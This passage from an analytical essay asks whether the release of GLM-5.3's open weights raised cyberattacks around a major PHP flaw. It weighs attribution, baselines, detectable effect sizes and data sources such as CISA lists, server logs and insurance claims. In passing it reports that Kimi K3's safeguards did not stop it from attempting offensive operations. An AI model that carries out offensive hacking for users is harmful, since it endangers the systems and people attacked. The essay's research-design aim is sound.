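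Amazon's record, if correct, suggests that somebody outside the group handling the repair knew of the flaw before the public did. That person might have found it with GLM-5.3 or a closed model, or heard about it from someone in the group. The recorded attempt might even have been a researcher's test. A log of an attempted break-in shows what reached the server, but usually not which tool produced it. The attributions to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon concern the people who found the flaws, not the attackers. They are no better evidence that the attackers used closed models than the release date is that they used GLM-5.3.

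Much of the visible damage came from precautions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Silcock mentions Wikimedia, the art website DeviantArt and British government services among those affected. The leak made this worse, because website owners learned of the danger about a day before they could repair it. The shutdowns did harm, but people could have ordered them even if no attacker had used the flaws and Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. Silcock's figure of upwards of 70% of the internet is the share the flaws affected, not the share attackers damaged.

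### Applying the earlier steps

**Target effect.** Lambert and the people Lambert criticises were arguing about several different effects. One is the effect of Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3's weights rather than offering the model only through its own service. This effect may have been small, because attackers could already use Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 had outperformed GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests, and NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For someone who already had Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 added only its advantage over that model, and only until the next open-weight model matched it.

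A six-month delay from 28 August for every open-weight model of this ability would have lasted until late February, long after the PHP repair. Z.ai's two-week pause ended 54 days before the repair. The PHP flaw is therefore an example of how a longer delay could help, but only if an attacker used such a model in those 54 days.

The weights came out on 28 August, but the baseline should end no later than the announcement on 14 August. It may have to end earlier because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had anonymously offered a variant, GLM-5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. A researcher would have to find out when users began trying it.

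Confirmed break-ins would be the best outcome to count, whether or not AI was involved, dated by when the attacker first got in. Many victims discover a break-in months later, so the figures for September and October will still be incomplete in December. Counts of newly reported flaws are available sooner, but using them would attribute Calif's work in July and August to a model that was not yet available.

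Closed models cause the most trouble for a before-and-after comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, so comparable ability was available in closed models months before GLM-5.3. Irregular had also seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, so a rise in attacks in the autumn could be a late effect of closed models from the spring or an early effect of the open-weight models that had caught up with them.

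The criminals who gained most from GLM-5.3 should be those who couldn't get past the safeguards on closed models. Nobody can identify their victims in the statistics, which also makes it harder to choose a comparison group.

A researcher might compare break-ins through software that GLM-5.3 is good at attacking with a comparison group of break-ins through software it is bad at attacking. But closed models had already learned many of the same skills, and PHP is so common that few organisations escaped the emergency. In October, security staff presumably dropped other work to repair PHP. If that left the comparison group's software less well protected, attacks on it would rise too, and difference-in-differences would underestimate the effect of GLM-5.3's release. The study would be more credible if researchers could find skills that closed models had learned at least a year earlier and that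 open-weight models acquired only with GLM-5.3. There may be very few such skills, because open-weight models lag closed ones by only four to seven months.

**Detectable effect.** CISA's list of exploited flaws gives a rough idea of what the public data could reveal. By 0dayNews' count, CISA added 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 24 a month. Suppose that this rate also held in July and would have continued without the release. A researcher would then have about 170 flaws from January to July as a baseline, and the formula for a single series gives these results:

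| Period after the release | Smallest detectable rise, Poisson counts | Smallest detectable rise, variance five times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| September only | 84% | about 290% |
| September to November | 48% | about 140% |

When Lambert wrote in early October, only September's figures were complete. Even under the most favourable assumption, the number of newly exploited flaws would have had to almost double before a study was likely to detect the increase. A rise of 20% or 30%, which would fit Lambert's forecast of an acceleration, would probably have gone undetected even by the end of November.

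The list grew faster later in the year. KBY Technologies counted 324 additions up to 27 November. If it counts the same way as 0dayNews, 178 of those were added since the start of July, or about 36 a month, which is about 50% more than before. This is roughly the smallest rise detectable in three months of Poisson counts. It is poor evidence against GLM-5.3, because the period includes July and August, when the weights were not yet public, and because closed models improved over the same months.

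### Data that could settle part of the question

The monthly figures on CISA's list would at least show whether the increase started before 28 August. If it did, something other than GLM-5.3's weights must have started it. This is easy to check because 0dayNews publishes a count for every month, but CISA can list a flaw well after the first attack.

Investigators could learn more from old server logs. They now know what an attack on the PHP flaws looks like, so hosting companies can search the traffic they have stored since the beginning of August. If they find no attempts before 17 October, attackers probably did not exploit the flaws on a large scale in the first seven weeks after the weights came out. A series of attempts starting soon after 28 August would be more worrying, but investigators would still have to find out whether the attackers used GLM-5.3, for example from a seized computer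 or the records of a company that hosts the model.

Researchers could also test whether GLM-5.3 can find the main PHP flaw. They could give it PHP's code as it stood in August, without internet access or hints about where to look, and record how often it succeeds and at what cost. The published weights date from before the repair, so the model can't have memorised it, which removes much of the problem that Irregular found in its tests. Running Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the same code would show how much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do with open-weight models. If none of the three found the flaw in thousands of attempts, an attacker would be unlikely to have found it with one of them. If only GLM-5.3 found it, and did so cheaply, the logs from September would become much more important.

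Insurance claims are probably the best source on damage. By the spring of 2027, insurers should have received most claims for break-ins that began between September and November, and could compare them with earlier years at the same stage of reporting. The claims could show whether damage rose substantially, but they won't separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of the closed models of the same months.
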